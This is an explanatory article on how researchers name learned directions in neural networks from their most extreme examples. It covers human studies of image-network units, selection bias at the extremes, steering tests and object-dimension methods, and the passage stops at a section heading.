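# How people interpret learned directions in neural networks from extreme examples

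## What a learned axis is and how its extreme examples are read

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. To understand how a network works, researchers often look for directions in the space of these numbers. A direction might run from cheerful texts to gloomy ones, or from photographs of animals to photographs of tools. Algorithms find thousands of these directions but return only their coordinates, so someone has to work out what each one represents. A common method is to rank a large collection of inputs along the direction, show a person the inputs at the top or at both ends, and ask them to name the direction.

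The idea is older than today's neural networks. In the 1950s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly in response to oriented edges and became known as an edge detector. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts from this experiment and describes its counterpart in machine learning, where researchers commonly study the nine images that most strongly activate an artificial neuron.

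### Activations, axes and scores

An *activation*, written h(x), is the list of numbers that a network computes at some layer for an input x. In a large language model the list usually holds several thousand numbers, and the model computes one list for every token, that is, for every word or piece of a word. A *learned axis* is a direction v in the space of activations that some algorithm has found. The *projection score* of an input is the dot product of its activation with the axis:

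s(x) = v·h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_d h_d(x)

If v has length 1, the score is the signed distance from the origin along the axis. Some methods subtract the average activation first, which shifts every score by the same amount and so does not change the ranking.

A two-dimensional example shows how a text is scored on an axis. The axis is v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the example uses five short texts with invented activations. The top text has activations (3, 1), so its score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0.

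| Text | Activation h(x) | Score s(x) |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful! | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| We loved every minute! | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| The train leaves at noon. | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| The room was cold and dirty. | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |
| I want my money back. | (−1, −3) | −2.6 |

The texts at the two ends are the *extreme examples*. Someone who saw them would probably describe the axis as "praise versus complaint", and that description is a *label*. But the two top texts are also the only ones that end in exclamation marks, so the label "exclamation marks" fits the ranking of these five texts equally well.

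### Where axes come from

The simplest axis is that of a single neuron. Each position in the activation holds one neuron's output, so a neuron's axis is the vector with a 1 at its position and 0 everywhere else (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*). In the table above, the first neuron's axis is (1, 0), and it ranks the texts in the same order as v, except that the last two are swapped. Many networks replace a neuron's negative values with zero. This makes the neuron *one-ended*, meaning that its output is either zero or positive and only the examples at its high end are informative. Some language models instead have gated neurons, which multiply two quantities together. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that such a neuron can be strongly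 positive or strongly negative, so it adds its output vector to the model's internal state in some contexts and subtracts it in others. A label based only on the top examples would miss the contexts in which the neuron subtracts its output vector.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Components are *two-ended*, so both the high and the low end can be meaningful. Which end counts as high is arbitrary, because v and −v lie on the same line. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applied the method to 385 directions for personality traits in a language model. The first component accounted for 37% of the variance and organized traits of intellectual refinement and competence. The second accounted for 22% and organized traits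 of interpersonal warmth. Even a component with large variance can combine several concepts, because the algorithm only maximizes variance and does not separate concepts that vary together.

An axis can also be learned from texts labelled as one of two classes, and such an axis is two-ended. One method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, which gives the *difference of means*. The two praising texts in the table average (2.5, 1.5) and the two complaints (−1.5, −1), so their difference is (4, 2.5), nearly parallel to v. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the examples come in pairs that differ in one behaviour, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share. The other method trains a linear classifier to tell the classes apart and uses its weights as the axis.

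A classifier's weights and the difference of class means can point in different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write one standard classifier, the Fisher discriminant, as Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ describes how widely examples spread within each class. The factor Σ⁻¹ tilts the axis away from directions in which members of the same class differ a lot. The tilt can be large. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which covers 150 classifiers in two language models, the median cosine between the weights and a vector practically identical to the difference of means was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) Two axes from the same labelled data can therefore put different inputs at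 their extremes. The class labels show what such an axis predicts but not which properties of the inputs the prediction relies on, so researchers use extreme examples to investigate those properties.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. For each feature, the encoder takes a dot product with the activation, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero unless it is large enough. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that feature's direction and adds the results. The design assumes that any one token involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. Standard features cannot go below zero, and most inputs tie at zero, so there are extreme examples to look at only at the high end.

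Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, object that standard sparse autoencoders split a concept with two poles, such as male and female, into separate features. Their variant keeps the values of largest magnitude whatever their sign, and one of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that splitting uses two features for every axis with two poles. Someone who labels the features of a standard autoencoder may therefore name one pole without seeing the other.

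### From scores to a name

Researchers label an axis by choosing a dataset, scoring its examples along the axis, selecting some to display, collecting names for what they show, grouping the names and testing them. The choices made at each step can change the label.

A concept missing from the dataset cannot appear among the extreme examples. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature, draws the examples for one feature of the model Llama 3.1 8B from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, a little over three million tokens in total. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, warn that different datasets can lead to inconsistent labels, and that a feature can look dead because nothing in the dataset activates it.

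A text has one activation for every token, but ranking texts requires a single number for each, a problem that single images mostly avoid. Sadeghi and Becker read the last token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens when they test a label. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, average over all the tokens of a response. A maximum favours texts with one striking word, while an average favours texts that keep the same tone throughout, so the two can produce quite different top tens from the same axis.

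The researcher then chooses which examples to show. A one-ended feature has only top examples, but a two-ended axis can be shown from one end or both. Lu and colleagues list five roles at each end of their principal components, and *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) shows the five lowest and five highest images. Most displays leave out the middle of the ranking, which saves the viewer time but also removes the inputs most likely to contradict a label.

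Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, describe the remaining steps in unusual detail. They obtained their axes by independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose scores depart as far as possible from a bell curve, and fitted it to a million activations per layer in three small language models. The annotator sees each high-scoring token with its signed score and the surrounding text, and labels the two sides of an axis separately. If the pattern is unclear, the annotator also looks at middle-range, near-zero and opposite-sign examples. A proposed label then has to survive a test: the annotator writes new prompts that should produce a high score and close counterparts that should not. For an axis with the label "After", the sentence "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" scored −22.4 at the word "after". With "when" in its place the score was −1.0. (The label belongs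 to the negative side of this axis.)

Of 150 axes drawn at random, annotators labelled 127 with high confidence and found no reliable reading for 8. A second expert then tested the 127 labels on fresh prompts, judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none. This is good evidence that the labels hold up on new text, but weaker evidence about whether two people would independently choose the same label, because the second expert could see the first label. Some kinds of axis were also easier to label than others. Those with the most sharply peaked scores tended to respond to a single token or short phrase, which is easy to see in the top examples, while others depended on wording further back in the text.

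Studies differ in who names the axes. Lu and colleagues named their components themselves, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a language model, and other researchers recruit members of the public. When several people name the same axis, someone must also decide which answers count as the same, and a looser rule makes people appear to agree more. Liu and Han's second expert rewrote "Gaming language" as "video-game discourse", which clearly agrees with the original. It is harder to decide whether "praise" and "enthusiasm" agree.

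A *held-out test* checks a reading of the axis on inputs that were not used to form it. Liu and Han use new prompts. Klindt and colleagues describe a test in which participants see the nine images that excite a neuron most and the nine that excite it least, then choose which of two new images also excites it. Participants don't have to put the pattern into words, and the researcher can make the task harder by choosing new images with less extreme scores. A *random-direction control* repeats the display with a direction chosen at random, because people sometimes report patterns in random directions too.

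### Extreme examples are not typical examples

Most inputs score near the average, far from the extreme examples. Suppose someone scores 200,000 sentences and the scores follow a normal distribution. The top ten sentences are 0.005% of the data. Their scores start at about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean and average about 4.1. Someone who names the axis after reading only those ten sees none of the sentences within one standard deviation of the mean, which make up roughly two thirds of the data.

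Selection this severe makes side attributes look central. Take the exclamation marks from the earlier example, or rather some continuous measure of how emphatic a text's punctuation is, and suppose that it correlates with the score at r = 0.3. That is a weak link, in which the score accounts for r² = 9% of the variation in punctuation. But if the relation is linear, the expected value of the attribute, in standard deviations, is r times the score:

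0.3 × 4.1 ≈ 1.2

So the ten sentences average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in emphatic punctuation, and if scores and punctuation are jointly normal, about nine of the ten are above average. A person who sees them could reasonably label the axis "emphatic". But when two ordinary sentences differ by one standard deviation in score, their expected difference in punctuation is only 0.3 standard deviations.

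Showing both ends further sharpens the contrast, because the bottom ten sentences average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean in punctuation, about 2.5 below the top ten. A larger dataset also sharpens it. The top ten of only 1,000 sentences would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in score and 0.8 in punctuation. An attribute with a correlation of 0.9 would stand out three times as far as punctuation does, but people looking at ten sentences mostly notice whether an attribute is present, not how many standard deviations it is from the mean.

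Scores along real axes depart from the bell curve to varying degrees. Liu and Han found that scores along random directions come close to it. They found heavier tails for sparse autoencoder directions, and heavier still for their own components, so the extremes usually lie further out than 3.9.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem with images. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a neuron, the photograph does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible, and more photographs of birds on branches will not help. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) proposes showing the top images beside similar images that excite the neuron only weakly. If a bare branch were among the weak images, that would suggest the neuron responds to the bird.

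A label that fits an axis's most extreme examples may be wrong for less extreme ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in its performance on each image of a validation set. The 15 images that activated a neuron most, 0.03% of the set, accounted for an average of 0.258% of the neuron's total effect. These images mattered more than others, with over eight times their share of the effect, but nearly all of the effect came from the rest of the set. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided neurons' values into five bands and found that masking any one band changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of a network's predictions.

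### Three claims behind one label

Someone who labels an axis "praise" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is the descriptive claim that the examples shown have praise in common, which anyone can check by reading them. A stronger, predictive claim is that new texts with praise in them will score high and new texts without it will not, which has to be tested on held-out texts. The causal claim is that the network uses the direction for praise, so changing an activation along it would change the output accordingly. Testing this requires an intervention such as *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs and observing the output.

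*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer, six-level scale for claims about a feature, from its statistical presence in the activations up to an explanation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Successful reading of a property ranks near the bottom, and any claim near the top requires an intervention, because a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

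In practice, a label can predict what activates a feature without describing the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature whose most activating texts concern bidding and competitive offers, while the words it promotes in the output are forms of "war". Both labels fit, since the feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war", but this would be hard to guess from the texts or the promoted words alone. In their wider tests, labels written from top examples were generally better at predicting what activates a feature than what the feature does to the output.

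Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap in the directions themselves. In three language models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or positive sentiment differed from the one that best steered the model towards it. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detecting direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

A single steering run can also mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature of a small Qwen model that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top examples. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When a moderate multiple of the feature's direction was added, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of the samples were fully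 coherent. At double that strength, the disclaimers disappeared entirely.

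## Image network units and the choice of reference images

Extreme examples are useful to the extent that they help people predict what a network does with new inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first experiment on this for units in the middle of an image network, described in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Their held-out test needs no labels. Participants looked at *reference images* from the extremes of a unit and then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly.

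The network was Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its layers slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of activations with one value for every position. The researchers averaged each grid to get a single score per image, so a feature map could rank photographs from lowest to highest like any other axis.

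### Photographs against synthetic images

Participants saw reference images of two kinds. Natural ones were simply the photographs with the most extreme scores. Synthetic ones came from *activation maximization*, a procedure that builds an image to excite a chosen unit. It starts from random noise and works out how the unit's activation a(x) would change if each pixel of the image x became slightly brighter or darker. It then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process many times, often for thousands of steps:

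x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇a(x_t)

The gradient ∇a(x_t) gives how strongly the activation responds to each pixel, and η sets the size of the step. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it produces an image for the low end. On its own, the procedure tends to produce noisy patterns, so researchers randomly shift and rotate the image between steps or add terms that favour natural-looking pictures. When they want several images for one unit, they also add a term that favours differences between the images.

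Synthetic images seemed likely to remove the ambiguity of photographs such as the bird on a branch. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. The unit's top photographs would probably show whole birds, while a synthetic image optimized for it should contain only feathers.

In Experiment I, ten people who knew about such networks were tested on 45 feature maps. The researchers chose 36 of these at random from across the network and the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images from the top of the ranking, nine from the bottom, and two new photographs in the middle of the screen, one from each extreme. They chose the photograph they expected to activate the feature map strongly, rated their confidence, and then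 learned whether they were right. Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they stayed close to chance. Assuming that participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The result surprised Borowski and her co-workers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline.

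In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with a larger group of 260 people. Half saw photographs and half saw synthetic images. Accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, a wider gap than in the laboratory.

One possible reason is that synthetic images are very different from anything the network normally processes. They activated the feature maps about ten times as strongly as the top photographs. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early to match the photographs' activation, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

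Photographs were not more helpful than synthetic images for every unit. For one feature map, four of the ten participants answered correctly from synthetic images and nine from photographs, while another showed the reverse. Difficult feature maps often had very varied reference images, or images that shared an element matching no familiar concept. For some of the other feature maps, the researchers said they could not tell how participants had found the right answer.

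### One image or nine, one end or both

Experiment II tested how many reference images people need and whether they need images from both ends of a feature map's activation range. Its 23 participants worked with 80 feature maps and four displays: one top image, one image from each end, nine top images, or nine from each end. Participants answered correctly 73% of the time with a single top photograph and 64% with a single top synthetic image. With nine images from each end, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Photographs did better than synthetic images in all four displays. Showing more images and showing both ends each tended to help, especially with photographs. The rise from 73% to 91% reflects both changes, since the larger display has 18 images from both ends instead of one top image.

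Ten of these participants had experience with image networks and 13 did not. The researchers explained the task to the 13 in terms of a computer program's "favorite images". The two groups performed about equally well (p = 0.44), so it was reasonable to recruit members of the public for later experiments.

Published work on units often shows the ones that are easiest to interpret, so Borowski and colleagues also checked whether participants did better on hand-picked feature maps. In Experiment I, participants did slightly better on them, but the difference was not significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18). Pooling the two kinds of image gave a small but significant difference (p = 0.035). With ten participants and nine hand-picked maps, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

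It is less clear why the bottom images helped. Some participants said that when one new photograph obviously belonged with the bottom images, they ruled it out and chose the other. A person can do this without knowing what the top images have in common.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do with this strategy. They kept the bottom images but replaced the top ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still reached 60.0% accuracy for units of the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for those of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, compared with an expected 50%.

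The difference between these two figures reverses which network looks easier to interpret. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points, respectively, above what people achieve for the same networks without informative top images.

So part of the benefit of showing both ends comes from elimination. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the reader wants to know. Understanding a two-ended axis requires recognizing its low end as well as its high end. But for the feature maps in Inception V1, the bottom photographs help people choose between two pictures while revealing little about what the feature map passes on to the rest of the network, because Borowski and colleagues measured the maps before the step that sets negative values to zero.

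### Test images away from the extremes

A more serious limit of the task is that the new photographs were themselves extremes. In the displays with nine images per end, the photograph that people had to find ranked between 91st and 110th of 50,000, and the other was among the 20 lowest. The researchers chose such images to find out how well people could do under the best conditions, and warned that the results might not carry over to less extreme ones. Someone who scores 92% can tell the top of the ranking from the bottom, but may have no idea how the unit responds to the photographs in between, which make up nearly all of the 50,000.

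In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues first ran an easy version of the test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with reference photographs for every network, and less accurate with synthetic images wherever these were tested. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test progressively harder by keeping the same reference photographs but taking the test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations.

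Accuracy was already much lower with test images at the 99th percentile, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, it was close to chance at the 99th percentile, even though images at that level are still unusual. If activations followed a bell curve, the easy test images would lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, those at the 99th percentile 2.3, and those at the 85th percentile 1.0. A unit that people understood well in the easy version was not necessarily clear to them in a harder one, so the easy score is a poor guide to which labels will still work for less extreme images.

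Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes one defence of the reference images less plausible, namely that a unit behaves one way at its highest activations and another way just below them, so people could not be expected to infer the second behaviour from examples of the first. A smooth curve can still include several kinds of image, though, as with Oikarinen and Weng's neuron for snow and dogs.

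Progress in image recognition had also not made units in the nine networks any easier to understand. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. None had units that were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's, and those in the newest designs were slightly harder.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

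People can match a photograph to its references by general resemblance, without knowing which part of it the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their main 2021 experiment to test whether people can identify that part. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, 40% as wide as the image. By trying every position, they found where the square reduced the activation most and where it left the activation highest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that activated the unit more. They had either nine of the unit's most strongly activating images as references or no references.

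| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All the displays helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. Even 60% is above chance, because some answers are fairly obvious from the photograph alone. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible gets 63% right without any references. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the public, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

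The large advantage of photographs had disappeared. A plausible reason is that the two options were now versions of the same photograph, so overall resemblance to the references no longer helped. Participants had to know which part of the picture mattered, which top photographs often leave unclear. Synthetic images were no better than photographs, although they were supposed to solve this problem. However, the square could not follow the outline of a feature, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two versions differed more in activation, so a more precise way of hiding parts of the picture might reveal more understanding.

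The experiment did not test what the unit then does to the network's output.

### What the extremes cannot determine

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a mathematical reason to be cautious. Write f(x) for a unit's activation on an input x. Activation maximization looks for the input where f is highest, or lowest. If someone knows both inputs and their activations, how well can they predict f for any other input?

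They can always guess the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and this guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers prove that, without strong assumptions about f, no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 are enough to show why:

- f₁(x) = 0 up to x = ½, then 2x − 1
- f₂(x) = 2x up to x = ½, then 1

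Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = ½, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both functions, so for at least one of them the prediction will be off by ½ or more. They cannot tell whether the value at ½ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Both are ordinary functions that never decrease and consist of straight pieces, and a small neural network can compute either.

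The extremes do determine f if it is constant or a straight line in a single variable. A projection score does not fall under this exception. It is a linear function of the activation, but the activation is not a linear function of the pixels, so the score is not one either.

Replacing synthetic images with photographs does not remove the problem. Two functions can agree on the top five or ten photographs in a dataset and still differ greatly on others, even quite similar ones.

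Geirhos and colleagues point out that the participants who reached 92% had an easier task, since one of the two photographs always had a very high activation and the other a very low one. They add that the theorem concerns guarantees, so a person's predictions can still be right if their way of generalizing from examples happens to suit the unit. But there is always another possible unit with the same extremes for which those predictions would be wrong, and the researchers know of no way to tell in advance which of the two a person is looking at.

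This account is fair, but it makes the theorem less alarming than it first sounds. The theorem does not show how often trained networks contain units that people's intuitions get wrong, which is the practical question and one that Geirhos and colleagues treat as open. The experiments partly answer it for image networks. People's intuitions work well at the extremes of a unit's activation but become much less reliable a short way inside them.

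Geirhos and his co-workers found separate evidence against synthetic images in particular. They studied Inception V1, where every unit in the final layer stands for a known class such as "cat", and compared the activations that different images produce in earlier layers. Two photographs of cats should produce fairly similar activations, and so should a photograph and a good synthetic image of a cat. But through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for synthetic images were about as similar to those for photographs of unrelated classes as to those for photographs of their own class. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore activate the right unit while producing different activations from photographs in earlier layers. The researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can make its synthetic images show almost anything while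 barely changing how it behaves on photographs. They recommend using synthetic images to come up with ideas about a unit, but not to confirm them.

### Automatic scores and newer tasks

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore tried to predict by computer which units people will find easy. Klindt and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity to choose between the two test images, then compared the results with people's choices. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the two matched moderately well, with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

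*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score for single units that correlates well with the earlier human results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) adds measures, tested in user studies, of how clear, similar or mixed a unit's top examples look. With such scores, researchers can screen every unit in a network. But a score that matches human performance on the easy task has the same weakness as the task, because it measures how well people separate the two extremes.

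Colin and colleagues (2026) used different tasks to study six vision transformers. They tested sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They chose features by how much they mattered for classifying ordinary photographs, rather than by how strongly they responded. For each feature, people saw one synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in those photographs. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. Neither task gave participants a wrong option to eliminate.

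Typical scores on the clicking task ran from 71 to 86, depending on the network, where chance is 50. People scored highest on a network trained in the older way, on labelled photographs. They scored lower on all four newer general-purpose networks of about the same size so, as in 2023, better networks did not automatically have clearer features. People also agreed more about what to call a feature in the network trained on labels.

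Features active in a small, well-defined part of the image were easier for people to understand. Across the six networks, this property correlated at 0.91 with success in the clicking task. But six networks is a small sample, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship when they tested a similar idea on individual units.

Methods for making synthetic images have also improved. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method called EnergyDPS and compares it with two others on 100 sparse autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models, who did not know which method had produced which images, judged how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest ratings. However, people can find a feature clear and still be wrong about it. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants who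 described features were most confident about those of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, but agreed least about what those features were. Participants who did the clicking task also located DINOv2's features least accurately.

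## Object dimensions named from grids of graded images

Researchers can also look for a small set of dimensions that would explain judgments of similarity, rather than interpret the neurons and feature maps already in a trained network. If people often group a tomato with a fire engine, redness is a likely reason, and given enough such groupings, an algorithm can find something close to a redness dimension without any information about colour. Researchers first used this approach to study people and later applied it to image networks. When they asked people to name a network's dimensions, they also showed lower-ranked images, which most of the displays described so far leave out.

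### Learning dimensions from the odd one out

In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed online workers photographs of three objects and asked which was least like the other two. The photographs had no captions and came from 1,854 object categories. The third object affects which two objects seem most alike. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but with lipstick if the third object is a rock. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 1,450,119 judgments, which cover just over 0.1% of all possible triplets.

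Their method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), gives every object i a list of weights x_i, one for each dimension. No weight can be negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their weights:

S_ij = x_i · x_j

When people see objects i, j and k, the probability that they pair i with j, and so pick k as the odd one out, is

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

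Here is one triplet with invented weights on three dimensions. The names are only for the reader, since the algorithm works with unnamed columns.

| Object | Food | Metal | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Hammer | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The tomato and the fire engine share only redness, so their similarity is 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2. The fire engine and the hammer share only metal, so theirs is 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5. The tomato and the hammer share nothing, so their similarity is 0. The exponentials of these numbers are 3.32, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 8.80. The model therefore predicts that 51% of people will choose the tomato as the odd one out, 38% the hammer and 11% the fire engine. If a strawberry with weights (1.4, 0, 1.1) replaces the hammer, the tomato and the strawberry have a similarity of 3.2, and the fire engine has a 78% probability of being the odd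 one out.

To learn the weights, the algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ x_if

The first sum runs over all the judgments and shrinks as the model assigns higher probabilities to the pairs that people chose. The second adds up all the weights, so increasing a weight lowers the total only if it improves the predictions enough. This makes the result *sparse*, meaning that most objects have a weight near zero on most dimensions. λ sets how much the second sum counts, and Zheng and colleagues chose it by testing predictions on a tenth of the judgments, which they had set aside. They began with 90 dimensions, many of which shrank to almost nothing, and kept 49. The typical object had nonzero weights on 14 of these.

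The penalty also affects how finely the dimensions divide up the objects. If two dimensions are nearly identical, the algorithm can replace them with one that predicts almost the same choices and incurs a penalty about 30% smaller. "Dogs" and "other pets" might merge this way if the judgments hardly distinguish them. The researchers point out that a few merged dimensions may be easier to interpret than many that look redundant.

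Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) developed a later method, VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), which changes how the algorithm decides which weights and dimensions to keep. They objected that SPoSE discards dimensions below an arbitrary threshold, and that its penalty assumes a distribution of weights that most of its dimensions do not have. The two most important dimensions had a spike of weights at zero and a wide spread of larger ones. VICE assumes this shape and estimates how uncertain each weight is. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have weights confidently above zero. VICE predicted people's choices at least as well as SPoSE, and its dimensions were more consistent from one run to the next.

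### Twelve people and a graded grid

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same idea to an image classifier called VGG-16. Because a classifier cannot be asked which of three photographs is the odd one out, the researchers compared its activations for the three and counted the most similar two as the chosen pair. They used many such choices to learn the network's dimensions in the same way as for people, so the two sets of dimensions have the same format.

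Each dimension ranks the photographs by weight, much as a projection score does. But the method produces a list of weights for a fixed set of photographs, not a direction in activation space. To score a new photograph, someone first has to fit a model that predicts weights from activations.

Twelve participants named the network's dimensions. For each dimension, they saw a 5 by 6 grid of images, with the highest-weighted images in the first row and images from successively lower percentiles in the rows below. Each participant could give up to five labels. The researchers combined the answers into *word clouds*, with the most common labels shown largest.

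The lower rows help people decide how broad a label should be. Suppose the first row contains strawberries, cherries and a tomato, which fit "fruit" and "red" equally well. If the next rows show a fire engine and a red jumper, "red" is the better label, but if they show bananas and pears, "fruit" is better. More images from the top might never show which label is right, as with the bird on a branch.

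On a sparse dimension, weights can fall quickly towards zero, so the grid's lower rows may contain images that have little to do with the dimension. Unless the grid also shows the weights, someone who sees a mixed fourth row cannot tell whether the concept is broad or the images in that row have weights near zero. The grid also lacks deliberately chosen contrasts, so people may never see the low-weighted red car that would show them the dimension responds only to red fruit.

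Word clouds keep minority readings visible. If eight people write "round" and four write "wheels", both words appear, whereas a single agreed label would hide the second. However, a cloud can misrepresent how much people agree. Synonyms such as "shiny" and "glossy" appear as separate, smaller words, so people who agree may seem to disagree. Allowing five labels per person has the opposite effect, because two people are then more likely to share a word even when their main readings differ.

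The participants' labels covered kinds of object, such as animals, and visual properties, such as colour and shape. Two members of the laboratory, who did not know whether a dimension came from people or from the network, also sorted the dimensions by type. They agreed about 82% of the time on whether a dimension was visual, *semantic* (about what the objects are or mean), mixed or unclear, and 90% of the time on whether it reflected one concept, several or none that they could identify. High agreement on these broad types does not show that people would choose the same label, since two people can agree that a dimension is visual while one calls it "round" and the other "shiny".

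The human dimensions were mainly semantic, while the network's were mainly visual. However, the human judgments used only one photograph per category. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* notes that dimensions learned this way may miss some of the visual variation among photographs of the same kind of object, so the human data may understate how much people rely on appearance.

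Mahner and colleagues also tested their interpretations of the network's dimensions with new images. They used an image generator to produce pictures with high weights on a chosen dimension, and edited photographs to see how the weights changed. The results mostly seemed to fit the labels. The edited photographs give stronger evidence, because a generated picture of a bright red strawberry would fit both "red" and "fruit". If someone changes only the strawberry's colour and the image's weight on the dimension drops, colour must matter. Neither test shows whether the network uses the dimension to classify images.

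In these tests, the network's dimensions looked about as orderly as the human ones. But when the researchers compared the two sets directly, they found substantial differences in how people and the network represented the images. A network dimension and a human dimension can therefore share a label such as "animals" and still rank many photographs differently, which people who saw only the top row of images for each might miss.

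### Dimensions shared by 162 networks

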